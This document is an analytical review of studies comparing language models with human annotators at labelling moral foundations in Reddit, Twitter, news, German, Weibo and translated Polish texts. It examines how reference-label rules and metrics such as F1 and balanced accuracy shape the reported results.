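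GPT-4 compares less favourably with the best coder for each foundation. It equalled that coder on care (both 0.87) and fairness (0.62 against 0.61), but scored lower on loyalty (0.39 against 0.49), purity (0.29 against 0.40) and authority (0.23 against 0.67). The last three results are based on few comments. Every recall figure for authority is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests that only four comments in that coder's set counted as expressing it. By the same reasoning, there were probably 14 comments for purity and 18 for loyalty. Which of six coders scores highest on only four comments depends mostly on luck.

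Equal F1 scores can also hide quite different labelling. The best coder and GPT-4 scored the same on fairness, but GPT-4 applied the label more freely. It found 84% of the comments the reference counted as fairness, but only 49% of its labels matched the reference. The coder found only 48% of those comments, but 85% of the coder's labels matched.

The reference label in this test probably favoured annotators who assign labels freely. About three quarters of the everyday comments in the corpus have exactly three coders, and setting one aside leaves two. Bulla and colleagues describe the reference label as a majority, but they count a label when at least half the coders gave it, so for these comments one coder is enough. This is the same as the any-annotator rule, and a coder who labels sparingly will miss many of the labels it counts.

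### Instructions or training examples

All the results so far come from zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets only instructions. Abdurahman and colleagues asked whether researchers who already have labelled examples would do better to train a model on them. On 2,983 posts, they compared GPT-3.5, used in three ways, with BERT, an older and far smaller language model that they trained on a separate set of posts. They also included LIWC, a program that counts words from a psychological dictionary.

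| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.53 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, a few examples in the prompt | 0.32 |
| LIWC | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 0.22 |

GPT-3.5 did worse than counting words when it had only instructions, but it did best after training on the same examples as BERT. Its low zero-shot score therefore doesn't show that it was incapable of the task. The training examples conveyed much more of what these coders meant by each foundation than the instructions did. Examples help less when they are only placed in the prompt. Bulla and colleagues gave Mixtral 12 examples this way, and its overall F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.48.

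Abdurahman and colleagues also found that zero-shot GPT-3.5 agreed with some coders more than others. The odds of agreement were 4% lower with conservative coders, 30% lower with collectivist coders and 142% higher with individualist coders. But so few people did most of the labelling that the difference linked to a trait like collectivism may reflect the habits of one or two coders.

Trained classifiers often transfer poorly to new material. Rathje and colleagues found that GPT labelled several moral foundations in Reddit comments better than a BERT model trained on tweets, and they consider this flexibility GPT's main advantage. Abdurahman and colleagues concluded from the same results that BERT still had the better overall average, scoring higher than GPT-4 on authority and purity but lower on care and loyalty.

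In the baselines from Trager and colleagues, BERT had lower F1 scores on Reddit comments when it was trained on tweets instead of Reddit comments. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.43 for care and from 0.51 to 0.34 for purity. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.534 for care, which is between BERT's two scores, and 0.192 for purity, which is below both. The better choice for care therefore depends on whether a researcher has labelled examples from the same kind of text, while for purity BERT did better even when its examples came from another platform.

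Skórski and Landowska repeated the comparison with models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their fine-tuned model was DeBERTa, a newer variant of BERT. The table shows F1 on the Reddit comments with their simpler prompt.

| | DeBERTa, trained on Reddit | DeBERTa, trained on tweets | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any foundation | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
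| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

They conclude that fine-tuning remains superior to prompting. The table supports this for a researcher who has thousands of labelled comments from the same source. But the DeBERTa model in the first column was trained on four fifths of the corpus, so it had also learned these coders' habits. When DeBERTa was trained only on tweets, its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 disappeared on care and loyalty and shrank to four to seven points on the other three foundations.

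### Too many labels or too few

The studies seem to contradict each other about whether models label too much or too little content as moral. In the experiment by Abdurahman and colleagues, zero-shot GPT-3.5's odds of calling a post moral were more than 13 times those of the human raters. GPT-4 with one prompt also labelled too much content as moral in the study by Bulla and colleagues. Skórski and Landowska instead report that language models systematically miss moral content. On Reddit, o4-mini found 53% of the comments labelled care, 23% of those labelled authority and 14% of those labelled purity.

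These studies differ in their reference labels as well as their models and prompts. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Skórski and Landowska used the any-annotator rule, which makes every foundation far more common than under a majority rule. The next table shows the share of Reddit comments with each label. The majority figures are approximate because they are Trager and colleagues' counts divided by 16,123, with equality and proportionality added together. The other two columns follow from the precision, recall and false positive rates that Skórski and Landowska report.

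| | Majority rule | Flagged by o4-mini | Any-annotator rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 13% | 25% | 26% |
| Fairness | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| Authority | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| Loyalty | 4% | 9% | 11% |
| Purity | 2% | 8% | 10% |

For every foundation, o4-mini flagged more comments than people did under the majority rule and fewer than they did under the any-annotator rule. The same answers would therefore count as over-labelling in a study that used the first rule and under-labelling in one that used the second. The estimated share of Reddit comments that appeal to authority is 6% under the majority rule, 12% from o4-mini and 19% under the any-annotator rule, so the choice between the two rules matters as much as the choice between people and the model.

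The any-annotator rule also makes low recall hard to avoid, for people as well as models. When only one of three coders marks a comment as purity, the coders' average recall on that comment is one third. Around four fifths of the purity labels in the table disappear under the majority rule, so they must have come from fewer than half of a comment's coders. Given this disagreement among coders, Claude Sonnet 4's recall of 0.31 for purity looks less poor.

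Too few labels can't fully explain the low recall. The error rates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that it gave about 7% more foundation labels than the any-annotator rule produced, while o4-mini gave about 22% fewer. Skórski and Landowska describe all the models as too cautious, which fits o4-mini but not Claude on this corpus. Claude often put its labels on different comments than the coders did. In 58% of the comments that Claude flagged for authority, no coder had flagged it.

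The researchers' attempt to fix the problem with better prompts supports the same conclusion. They told the models more firmly that a comment can express several foundations and that they should miss as few as possible. Claude Sonnet 3.7's recall for loyalty rose from 0.42 to 0.74, but its precision fell from 0.35 to 0.20 and its F1 from 0.38 to 0.32. It now flagged some foundation in 79% of the comments where no coder had found one. The prompt made the model apply labels more readily, but no better at telling which comments deserved one. DeBERTa was better at this. At one setting, it missed 20% of the loyalty comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the others, compared with 26% and 35% for Claude with the new prompt.

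*The Moral Gap* shows that language models trailed a trained classifier, but not whether they trailed people, because it does not include scores for individual coders. Skórski and Landowska addressed that question in their later study of three corpora, where they estimated the coders' error rates.

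## Ranking models among human annotators

For *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska ran three models on all three English corpora, more than 100,000 texts in total. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read one text at a time and marked each of the five foundations true or false. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but noticed no significant difference.

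The researchers estimated how often each annotator, human or model, misses a moral foundation and how often each marks one that is absent. They did not treat the majority vote, or any other fixed label, as the truth. They then ranked each model among the human annotators.

### Error rates without an answer key

The method comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate, without knowing patients' true answers, how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes. They assumed that each item has one hidden true label and that each annotator has a fixed error profile. For a yes/no label, this is a miss rate and a false alarm rate.

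Neither the true labels nor the profiles are known at the start, so the method estimates them together. One way is to start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and compare each annotator with it to get a first set of profiles. The profiles then improve the guess, because a yes from someone who rarely raises false alarms is better evidence than a yes from someone who marks everything. The better guess gives better profiles, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Skorski and Landowska's program instead adjusts all the profiles at once, in up to 2,000 small steps, to find the same kind of solution.

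For text i, the chance that the true label is k is

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the hidden label and πₖ is how common label k is. The last term is the chance that annotator j would give the label yᵢⱼ if k were the true label, multiplied over everyone who labelled the text. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

The researchers also chose priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can override. They treated every prevalence as equally likely. For the error profiles, they used a Dirichlet distribution with weights of 2 for the correct label and 0.5 for each wrong one. With two labels, this means they expected annotators to be right 80% of the time, but gave that expectation no more weight than two or three actual labels.

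Suppose 10% of comments express loyalty, and each coder misses half of those comments and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. Three coders read a comment, and only one marks loyalty. A model that misses 10% of the comments expressing loyalty and wrongly marks 15% of the rest also marks it.

| | If loyalty is present | If loyalty is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One coder answers yes | × 0.50 | × 0.05 |
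| Two coders answer no | × 0.50 × 0.50 | × 0.95 × 0.95 |
| Result for the three coders | 0.0125 | 0.0406 |
| The model answers yes | × 0.90 | × 0.15 |
| Result with the model | 0.0113 | 0.0061 |

Based on the coders' labels alone, the chance that loyalty is present is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406), or about 24%. The majority rule would count this comment as a no, while the any-annotator rule would count it as a yes. Adding the model's yes raises the chance to about 65%.

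### Where the models ranked

Skorski and Landowska ranked annotators by balanced accuracy, calculated from the estimated profiles. The table gives each model's percentile.

| | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Reddit: DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 86 | 100 |
| Reddit: Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
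| Twitter: Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 83 | 100 |
| Twitter: DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 71 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| Twitter: Llama 4 Maverick | 42 | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 96 |
| News: Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 | 84 |
| News: DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 98 | 85 | 93 | 89 | 77 |
| News: Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 98 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 86 |
| News: GPT-5 mini | 92 | 81 | 76 | 45 | 46 | 49 |

The three main models reached the 75th percentile or higher in 38 of the 45 comparisons on individual foundations. The researchers' project page, *Estimating Human vs AI Moral Competences*, gives the range as the 75th to 100th percentile, which leaves out the seven comparisons that fell below it. No model was clearly the best. Claude did well most consistently, but it came last of the three on loyalty and authority in the news corpus.

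GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that appears only in the news results, was close to the average crowdworker on loyalty, authority and sanctity. A recent model therefore does not necessarily rank high, even against people with limited training.

The other exception is judging whether a text has any moral content. The Reddit percentiles move in steps of one seventh, which fits a ranking of six coders plus the model. If so, DeepSeek and Llama, both at the 14th percentile, would each rank last, below all six coders. Their balanced accuracy was 68% and 62%, against an average of 75% for people.

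False alarms that look tolerable for one foundation probably add up over five. Llama's false alarm rates on Reddit ranged from 10.5% for sanctity to 28.8% for fairness. If these mistakes were independent, Llama would find at least one foundation in about 66% of the comments that had none, while the average coder would do so in 26%. The real figures will be lower if the mistakes cluster on the same comments, but the models would still be the ones with the larger problem. (The perfect scores for "any moral content" in news mean little, because that category has only positive labels there.)

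Only six coders labelled the Reddit data, so outranking one more or one fewer of them moves a model by 14 points. The tables also give only the best-fitting estimate for each rate, without a margin of error, although the researchers' software can produce one.

### Misses and false alarms

Averaged over corpora and foundations, the models missed 19.4% of the cases that the method counted as true, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly flagged 16.1% of the remaining texts, compared with 10.1% for people. Averages over the five foundations and the three main models differ a good deal between corpora.

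| | Misses, models | Misses, people | False alarms, models | False alarms, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Twitter | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| News | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

On Reddit, the models' false alarm rates are almost three times as high as people's, although Skorski and Landowska describe the models' rates as slightly higher. This matters because most comments don't express any given foundation. If a foundation is present in 10% of comments, the average coder marks it in about 10% and the average model in about 24%. The coder finds only half of the true cases but still gives a much better estimate of how common the foundation is.

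The gap between Claude's miss rate and the average coder's was widest for care. On Reddit, Claude missed 5.3% of care cases, while the average coder missed 42.4%. On Twitter, Claude missed 7.2%, but it also marked care in 35.8% of the tweets where the method found none.

### The model's vote on its own score

*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article from Kozminski University, where Landowska works, describes a benchmark built from people's labels, against which the researchers then compared the models. In the paper, Skorski and Landowska instead fitted the method separately for each model and corpus, each time with the model as an additional annotator. The code in their appendix combines the evidence from all of a text's annotators in one formula and does not exclude the model. The model's answers therefore help determine the labels it has to match.

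In the loyalty example, the coders split two to one, and the result depends on the model's answer. The chance that loyalty is present is 65% if the model answers yes and 3% if it answers no.

Including the model among the coders can be valid, even though each coder's votes count towards that coder's own score. The method can allow for this if enough people read each text and the coders make mistakes independently, but both conditions are doubtful here.

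The news corpus has 73,001 annotations for 54,867 segments, so at least two thirds of the segments had only one human annotator. Adding the model gives those segments two annotators and no third to break a tie, so when the two disagree, the outcome depends on error rates estimated mostly from other segments. For care, Claude missed 9.1% of cases and the average crowdworker missed 59.8%, while both had a false alarm rate of 15.2%. If a fifth of the segments express care, a crowdworker's label counts for very little when Claude doesn't mark the same segment, because the chance that care is present is only 7%. When Claude marks a segment for care and the crowdworker doesn't, the chance is 51%.

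The crowdworkers' high miss rate may be inflated, because each of them checked an article for only one foundation. If the researchers treated the other four as absent, they may have counted someone who highlighted a passage for loyalty as having missed care in it. The models checked every segment for all five foundations. Their lead over people on news is therefore weaker evidence than their lead on Twitter and Reddit.

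Independence is a strong assumption. It requires that, among comments where loyalty is absent, one annotator's false alarm makes another's no more likely. Even if annotators work separately, this fails when some comments are more misleading than others. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) reports that the Dawid-Skene model does not reproduce the patterns in real rating data, and adds a measure of each item's difficulty to correct this.

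Suppose the model and the one coder who marked loyalty both took a joke literally, and that the model makes this mistake whenever a coder does. The model's yes then doesn't confirm the coder's. With the same overall error rates as before, the chance that loyalty is present should be about 22%, but the method still gives 65%, because it counts the model's yes as a probable hit and the other two coders' answers as probable misses. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three annotators, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. Assuming independence there leads to the wrong label, even with the correct error rates for each annotator.

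Mistakes the coders share can also count against the model. If all three coders overlook a subtle appeal to loyalty and the model labels it correctly, the method estimates a 9% chance that loyalty is present and treats the model's answer as a likely false alarm. Coders who took the same training and mostly share a political outlook may well overlook the same things. The bias could therefore favour the model or count against it, and the published figures don't show which.

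Much of the recent concern about this assumption is about language models that share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. That matters less here because Skorski and Landowska never put two models into the same analysis, but the general concern still applies. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that without independence, the usual method cannot give exact error rates, and researchers can at best narrow them to a range. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption, under which annotators need to be independent only among texts and annotators with similar recorded characteristics, and provides ways to check it. A simpler check would be to estimate the true labels from people alone and then score the model against those labels.

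### Whether people overlook moral content

Skorski and Landowska argue that human coders are too cautious, and that models strike a better balance between using weak signals of moral feeling and not speculating about what the writer meant. To support this, they selected posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert agreed with the models on most of them.

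This shows that some of the coders' blanks were real misses, but not how many, because the researchers chose posts where people were most likely to have missed something. They didn't report a similar check of posts that people had marked and the models had not, which could have revealed the opposite kind of mistake. The paper also doesn't give the number of posts or the exact share on which the expert agreed with the models.

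The paper prints three Reddit comments in which no coder found moral language but Claude did, and the researchers say Claude was right. In one, the writer wonders whether Emmanuel Macron, the French president, should get rid of Algeria's dictator, and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The complaint about France sounds like a moral reproach, so the coders may have been too strict.

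Another comment condemns a therapist for telling a man's wife things that she should have kept to herself, and rejects the excuse that the two are friends. Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity, for which it gave the unconvincing reason that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. But the trained coders probably saw something moral in a comment that contains the word "immoral". The Reddit coders could also label a comment as "thin morality", which Skórski and Landowska counted as no foundation in *The Moral Gap*. If they did the same here, the coders may have recognised the comment as moral without assigning it to any of the five foundations.

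In the third comment, someone scolds a cat owner for waiting a week without reporting the cat's theft to the police. Claude labelled the comment as authority because of the appeal to the police. Whether that reading is perceptive or too literal depends on how broadly a researcher defines authority.

All three examples are hard to reconcile with the ranking, because when no coder marks a foundation, the method usually treats it as absent. If the researchers are right about these comments, their method understates how well Claude did; otherwise, the models' false alarms are a bigger problem than the researchers suggest.

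There may also be no single right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the Dawid-Skene method assumes one true label per item and so counts real differences of opinion as errors. On a set of safe/unsafe judgments, the method estimated that annotators recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, close to guessing. A miss rate of about one half for moral foundations could arise in the same way. If one coder reads a tweet about abortion as fairness and another reads it as purity, the method will count at least one of them as wrong.

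Researchers at Kozminski University defend the models' readiness to mark moral content. They argue that in content moderation, overlooking a threat can do more harm than flagging a harmless post, so some false alarms are acceptable. That is reasonable for a system that passes posts on to a human moderator, but social scientists who count labels don't have this reason to prefer one mistake over the other.

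### A low F1 and a high rank

In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, published a month later, it missed 7.9%. Claude marked sanctity somewhat more often in the later study, in at least 9.5% of comments compared with about 9% before, but the reference label had also changed from an any-annotator rule to Dawid-Skene. Under the any-annotator rule, most sanctity labels on Reddit come from a minority of a comment's coders. Dawid-Skene discounts such labels unless other evidence supports them, which can include Claude's own positive label. Many comments that had counted as misses for Claude therefore probably no longer counted as sanctity.

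Under the majority rule, by contrast, if each coder misses half of the true cases, a majority of three will also miss half, and a model that finds the missed cases has those counted as false positives. The next table returns to the loyalty example and scores the model and a fourth coder, who is as good as the other three, in four ways. It assumes that all mistakes are independent.

| | Model | Fourth coder |
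|---|---|---|
| F1 against the majority of the three coders | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| F1 against the true label | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Balanced accuracy against the majority | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy against the true label | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The same model answers receive an F1 of 0.33, which suggests poor performance, and a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which is well above the coder's and suggests the model is better. Changing the reference label raises or lowers the scores of both the model and the coder, but the model's clear lead comes from using balanced accuracy, which barely penalises false alarms when a label is rare. In the abstract of the published version, Skorski and Landowska accordingly state that models rank in the top quarter "in terms of balanced accuracy". When Bulla and colleagues ranked GPT-4 by F1, its lead over the average coder was much smaller.

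With the average error rates on Reddit, as with the invented ones, whether models or coders have the higher F1 depends on how common the foundation is. If it is present in 10% of comments, a rate between the majority and any-annotator figures for both loyalty and authority, the average model and the average coder both have an F1 of 0.50. At 20% the models lead by 0.67 to 0.58, and at 5% the coders lead by 0.39 to 0.33.

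## Moral labels in languages other than English

All the comparisons so far used English text. Rathje and colleagues tested moral foundations only on English Reddit comments. In the study's 11 other languages, they tested only whether GPT could recognise sentiment (Arabic and eight African languages), emotions (Indonesian) or offensiveness (Turkish). The study's title and abstract can give a different impression, because the title calls GPT an effective tool for multilingual text analysis and the abstract reports accurate results in 12 languages.

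A model that labels emotions well may label moral foundations poorly, even within one language. In English, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.78 for emotions but averaged only 0.34 for foundations. To measure how well models label moral content in other languages, researchers need moral labels from people who read those languages, and few collections of such labels exist.

### Tweets in four languages

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 tweets: 704 in English, 621 in Italian, 608 in Persian and 1,067 in Portuguese. The tweets come from earlier collections made for research on hate speech, and about half are hateful. Native speakers decided whether each tweet had moral content. If it did, they gave it one to three of ten labels, which separate virtues from vices, and highlighted the words that justified each label.

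The researchers then gave the task to Llama 3.3 70B and a GPT-4o model, listed as the smaller GPT-4o mini in the text but as GPT-4o in the results table. They tried three prompts: instructions only, instructions with four examples, and a request to reason step by step. F1 was between 0.61 and 0.84 for hate speech and much lower for moral labels.

| Moral-label F1 | English | Italian | Persian | Portuguese |
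|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Llama, four examples | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Llama, step by step | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Only five of the 24 scores are above 0.35, all of them in Italian. The scores are low even though the scoring rule was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the annotator's labels, so a model could miss two of three labels and still get credit.

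In another respect the task was harder than those on the Reddit corpus, because it kept virtue and vice separate, whereas researchers using that corpus usually merged them. One English tweet says that nobody should suffer for being different, and the annotator labelled it harm, presumably because it mentions suffering. A model that answered care would be right under the merged scheme but wrong here. The gap between hate speech and moral labels is also partly due to the number of possible answers, because a model that guesses will be right far more often with two than with eleven.

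Trager, Vargas and colleagues write that Persian and Portuguese scored consistently lower, which they take as a sign that models struggle with underrepresented languages. They add that the Persian script may be part of the problem. Their results don't fit this explanation well. If a shortage of training data were the main reason for the low scores, English should have scored highest. Instead, averaged over both models and all prompts, English scored lowest of the four languages, at 0.27, with Portuguese and Persian at 0.28 and Italian at 0.38. Under all three prompts, Persian scored slightly higher than English with Llama, and Portuguese scored higher than English with GPT-4o.

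The four sets of tweets differ in much more than language. Many of the Italian tweets are about politics and immigration, while the Portuguese ones date from the resignation of a justice minister under Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro. Tweets counted under harm contain 41% of the words in the English set but only 6% in the Portuguese set, where cheating is the largest category. Each language also had its own annotators, who had their own labelling habits.

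These scores are macro F1, which counts every label equally, so rare labels add a good deal of chance to them. The tweets counted under purity contain only 126 words in Italian and 339 in English, or about four Italian and nine English tweets of average length. A few answers that are right or wrong by luck could therefore move the whole score by several points.

English, Italian and Persian have no human baseline because only one person labelled the tweets in each language. The researchers discussed the labels with these annotators and refined the guidelines along the way. This may have made the labels more careful, but it doesn't show whether a second reader would have agreed. Llama's F1 of 0.32 in English could mean that Llama is poor at identifying moral content, or that the annotator's choices were hard for anyone to predict.

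Portuguese had two annotators, and their kappa was above 0.60 for all ten moral labels and for "non-moral". For a yes/no label, kappa can never be higher than F1, so the annotators' F1 with each other was also above 0.60 in every category. The models' best score in Portuguese was 0.32. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the annotators discussed their disagreements and resolved some misunderstandings before the final calculation. But the gap is still wide enough to suggest that these two models agreed with the annotators much less than the annotators agreed with each other.

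The models also agreed with people less than people agreed with each other about which words to highlight. Here the researchers used the same measure for both comparisons, dividing the number of words that both sides highlighted by the number that at least one did. The two Portuguese annotators scored between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on whether the highlight belonged to a tweet's first, second or third label, while the models scored between 0.10 and 0.34. The models' highlights were much longer than people's, which lowers the score even when a model has found the right passage.

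### Moral demands in German

Becker and colleagues instead studied whether passages in German texts use a moral value to back a demand. They call such a passage a moralization. In one example of a moralization, the writer complains that a mayor keeps quiet about child poverty while promoting prestige projects, and wants politicians held to account. A neutral description of researchers collecting data on child poverty doesn't count, although it mentions the same problem.

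Five people labelled the 150 texts in the main comparison: the project leader, two doctoral researchers with more than a year on the project, and two student assistants with a few months' experience. They worked from the same detailed prompts as the models. The students found moralizations in 23% to 24% of the texts, the three more experienced annotators in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. Becker and colleagues think that people start with a narrower everyday idea of moralizing and widen it as they get used to the project's definition.

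The experienced annotators agreed with each other most, by both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK. The models agreed with each other about as much as people did. The students' labels were closer to the models' than the experienced annotators' labels were, which is surprising because the students marked the fewest texts and the models the most.

The published counts can also be used to check for parity. All five people gave the same answer on 61% of the texts, four of the five did on another 19%, and the remaining 21% split three to two. Five people form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on a unanimous text, six agree when one person dissents, and four agree on a three-to-two split. On average, a pair therefore agreed on about 80% of the texts, a PABAK of 0.60.

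The average person marked 32% of the texts as moralizations, and the average model marked 59%. They must have disagreed on at least 27% of the texts, so their agreement was at most 73%, or a PABAK of 0.46. On average, the models fell short of parity on this task. A good model with a good prompt may have come closer, because the average includes some combinations of model and prompt with very low macro F1 scores on the full test set.

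| Macro F1 | Minimal instruction | Detailed steps | Detailed steps and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

A detailed definition helped every model. Asking the model to explain its reasoning helped Llama and Claude, hurt Mistral and made little difference to the other two, but it did make the models agree more with one another. Claude and Mistral, the two weakest models, were also the most consistent from one prompt to the next. Researchers could therefore be misled if they treat agreement between models, or between runs of one model, as evidence that the labels are right.

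The models' typical mistake was to flag a passage because it contained moral words such as "duty" or "responsibility", even if the writer was only describing or quoting someone. When they missed a moralization, it was usually because the demand was implicit. How much they over-labelled depends on the reference label, as it did on Reddit. In the corpus's own labels, which the project team reviewed repeatedly, 49% of the 150 texts are moralizations. A majority of the five annotators found moralizations in at most 43%.

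None of this tests foundation labels directly. Becker and colleagues asked the models to find each moral phrase and assign it to a foundation, and F1 was no higher than 0.22 even when partly overlapping phrases earned half credit. But a model had to choose both the right words and the right foundation. There is also no figure for how closely two people would have agreed, because a colleague reviewed and corrected the first annotator's work instead of labelling the phrases independently.

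### Chinese posts

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 posts from Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. Three trained undergraduates labelled every post, either with the ten virtue and vice labels or as nonmoral, using a coding guide adapted from the English Twitter corpus. Just over half of the posts were labelled nonmoral. The researchers expected moral language on Weibo to be restrained and indirect, partly because of Chinese habits of politeness and partly because of the platform's strict moderation.

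Agreement among the three annotators varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting animals | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Volunteers | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Hangzhou Asian Games | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Real estate | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Meeting of the Chinese and US leaders | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Volunteer army | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| People's livelihood | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The annotators also discussed the posts they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they calculated these figures before or after that discussion. If they did so afterwards, the highest values would be less impressive.

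GPT-4 had an overall F1 of 0.60, Llama 3 had 0.56 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 had 0.38. Qwen 2 had the highest precision of the three, at 0.75, but found only about a third of the labels. Being developed in China evidently did not give it an advantage in labelling Chinese posts.

GPT-4's score is higher than the 0.55 that Bulla and colleagues reported for it on filtered English comments. The two scores come from different texts and label schemes, so they don't show that GPT-4 is better in Chinese, but they also don't suggest that it fails outside English. The Weibo reference labels may have lowered the models' scores, because annotators often gave a post several labels and the researchers kept only the most significant ones. A model that named a real but secondary concern would get a false positive.

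The results for individual labels are less trustworthy. For purity, Cao and colleagues report that Qwen 2 has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.30, which would make its F1 0.39, but they report 0.52. In their discussion, they also call logistic regression, a much simpler method, the best performer, but they report no results for it.

It is unknown whether any of the models reached parity with people. The human figures are kappas for each topic and the model figures are F1 scores for each label, so the two are not directly comparable.

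### Translating the English corpora

Labelling a new corpus in every language is expensive. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate the Reddit and Twitter corpora, almost 52,000 posts, into Polish for about $200. Each Polish post kept the labels that American coders had given the English original.

He then trained the same kind of simple classifier once on the English posts and once on the Polish ones. He compared them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a text with the label higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

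| AUROC | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Purity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses were small, though larger for some topics, reaching 0.047 for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. The classifiers used LaBSE, which is designed to represent a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way, and this helps keep the gaps narrow. But Skórski also fully fine-tuned a different model in both languages, and the gap stayed below 0.02 in the cases he presents.

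He calls this result classifier parity, meaning that a classifier works about as well in Polish as in English. It doesn't mean that the classifier matches people in either language. No Polish reader labelled anything, so the experiment shows only that a Polish translation keeps the cues needed to predict how American coders labelled the original.

A translation can also change a text's moral tone while its label stays the same. One Reddit poster asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish version is coarser, so a Polish reader might see degradation in it where an American coder saw none in the original.

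Skórski attributes the larger losses on authority to real differences in how Polish speakers express it, but his data can't show this because they include no texts written by Poles and no Polish judgments. The weaker results in Polish must come from the translation or from how well the classifier handles the language. He recognises that native speakers need to relabel a sample, which would show how often the inherited labels are wrong for Polish readers.

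Skórski would rather translate a corpus and train a classifier on it than ask a language model for labels directly, because earlier research found models' moral reasoning to be inconsistent across languages. But a model that gives different moral advice in Polish and English could still recognise an appeal to loyalty in both. He didn't test direct labelling, although Claude had already translated every post and could easily have been asked to label both versions. That would also have allowed a comparison between languages on the same texts, which *MFTCXplain* lacks. The best argument for his preference is that, in English, classifiers trained on Reddit comments did better than prompted models.

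### Arabic, Hindi, Korean and other languages

The closest work in Arabic and Hindi is on moral decisions. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, translated one set of dilemmas into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and recruited people for each of these languages and for English. Three people chose between two actions for each dilemma. For some of the dilemmas, they also rated how much principles such as following rules or respecting rights influenced their choice. Kumar and Jurgens then tested whether three small models could predict a person's choice and reasons from information about that person.

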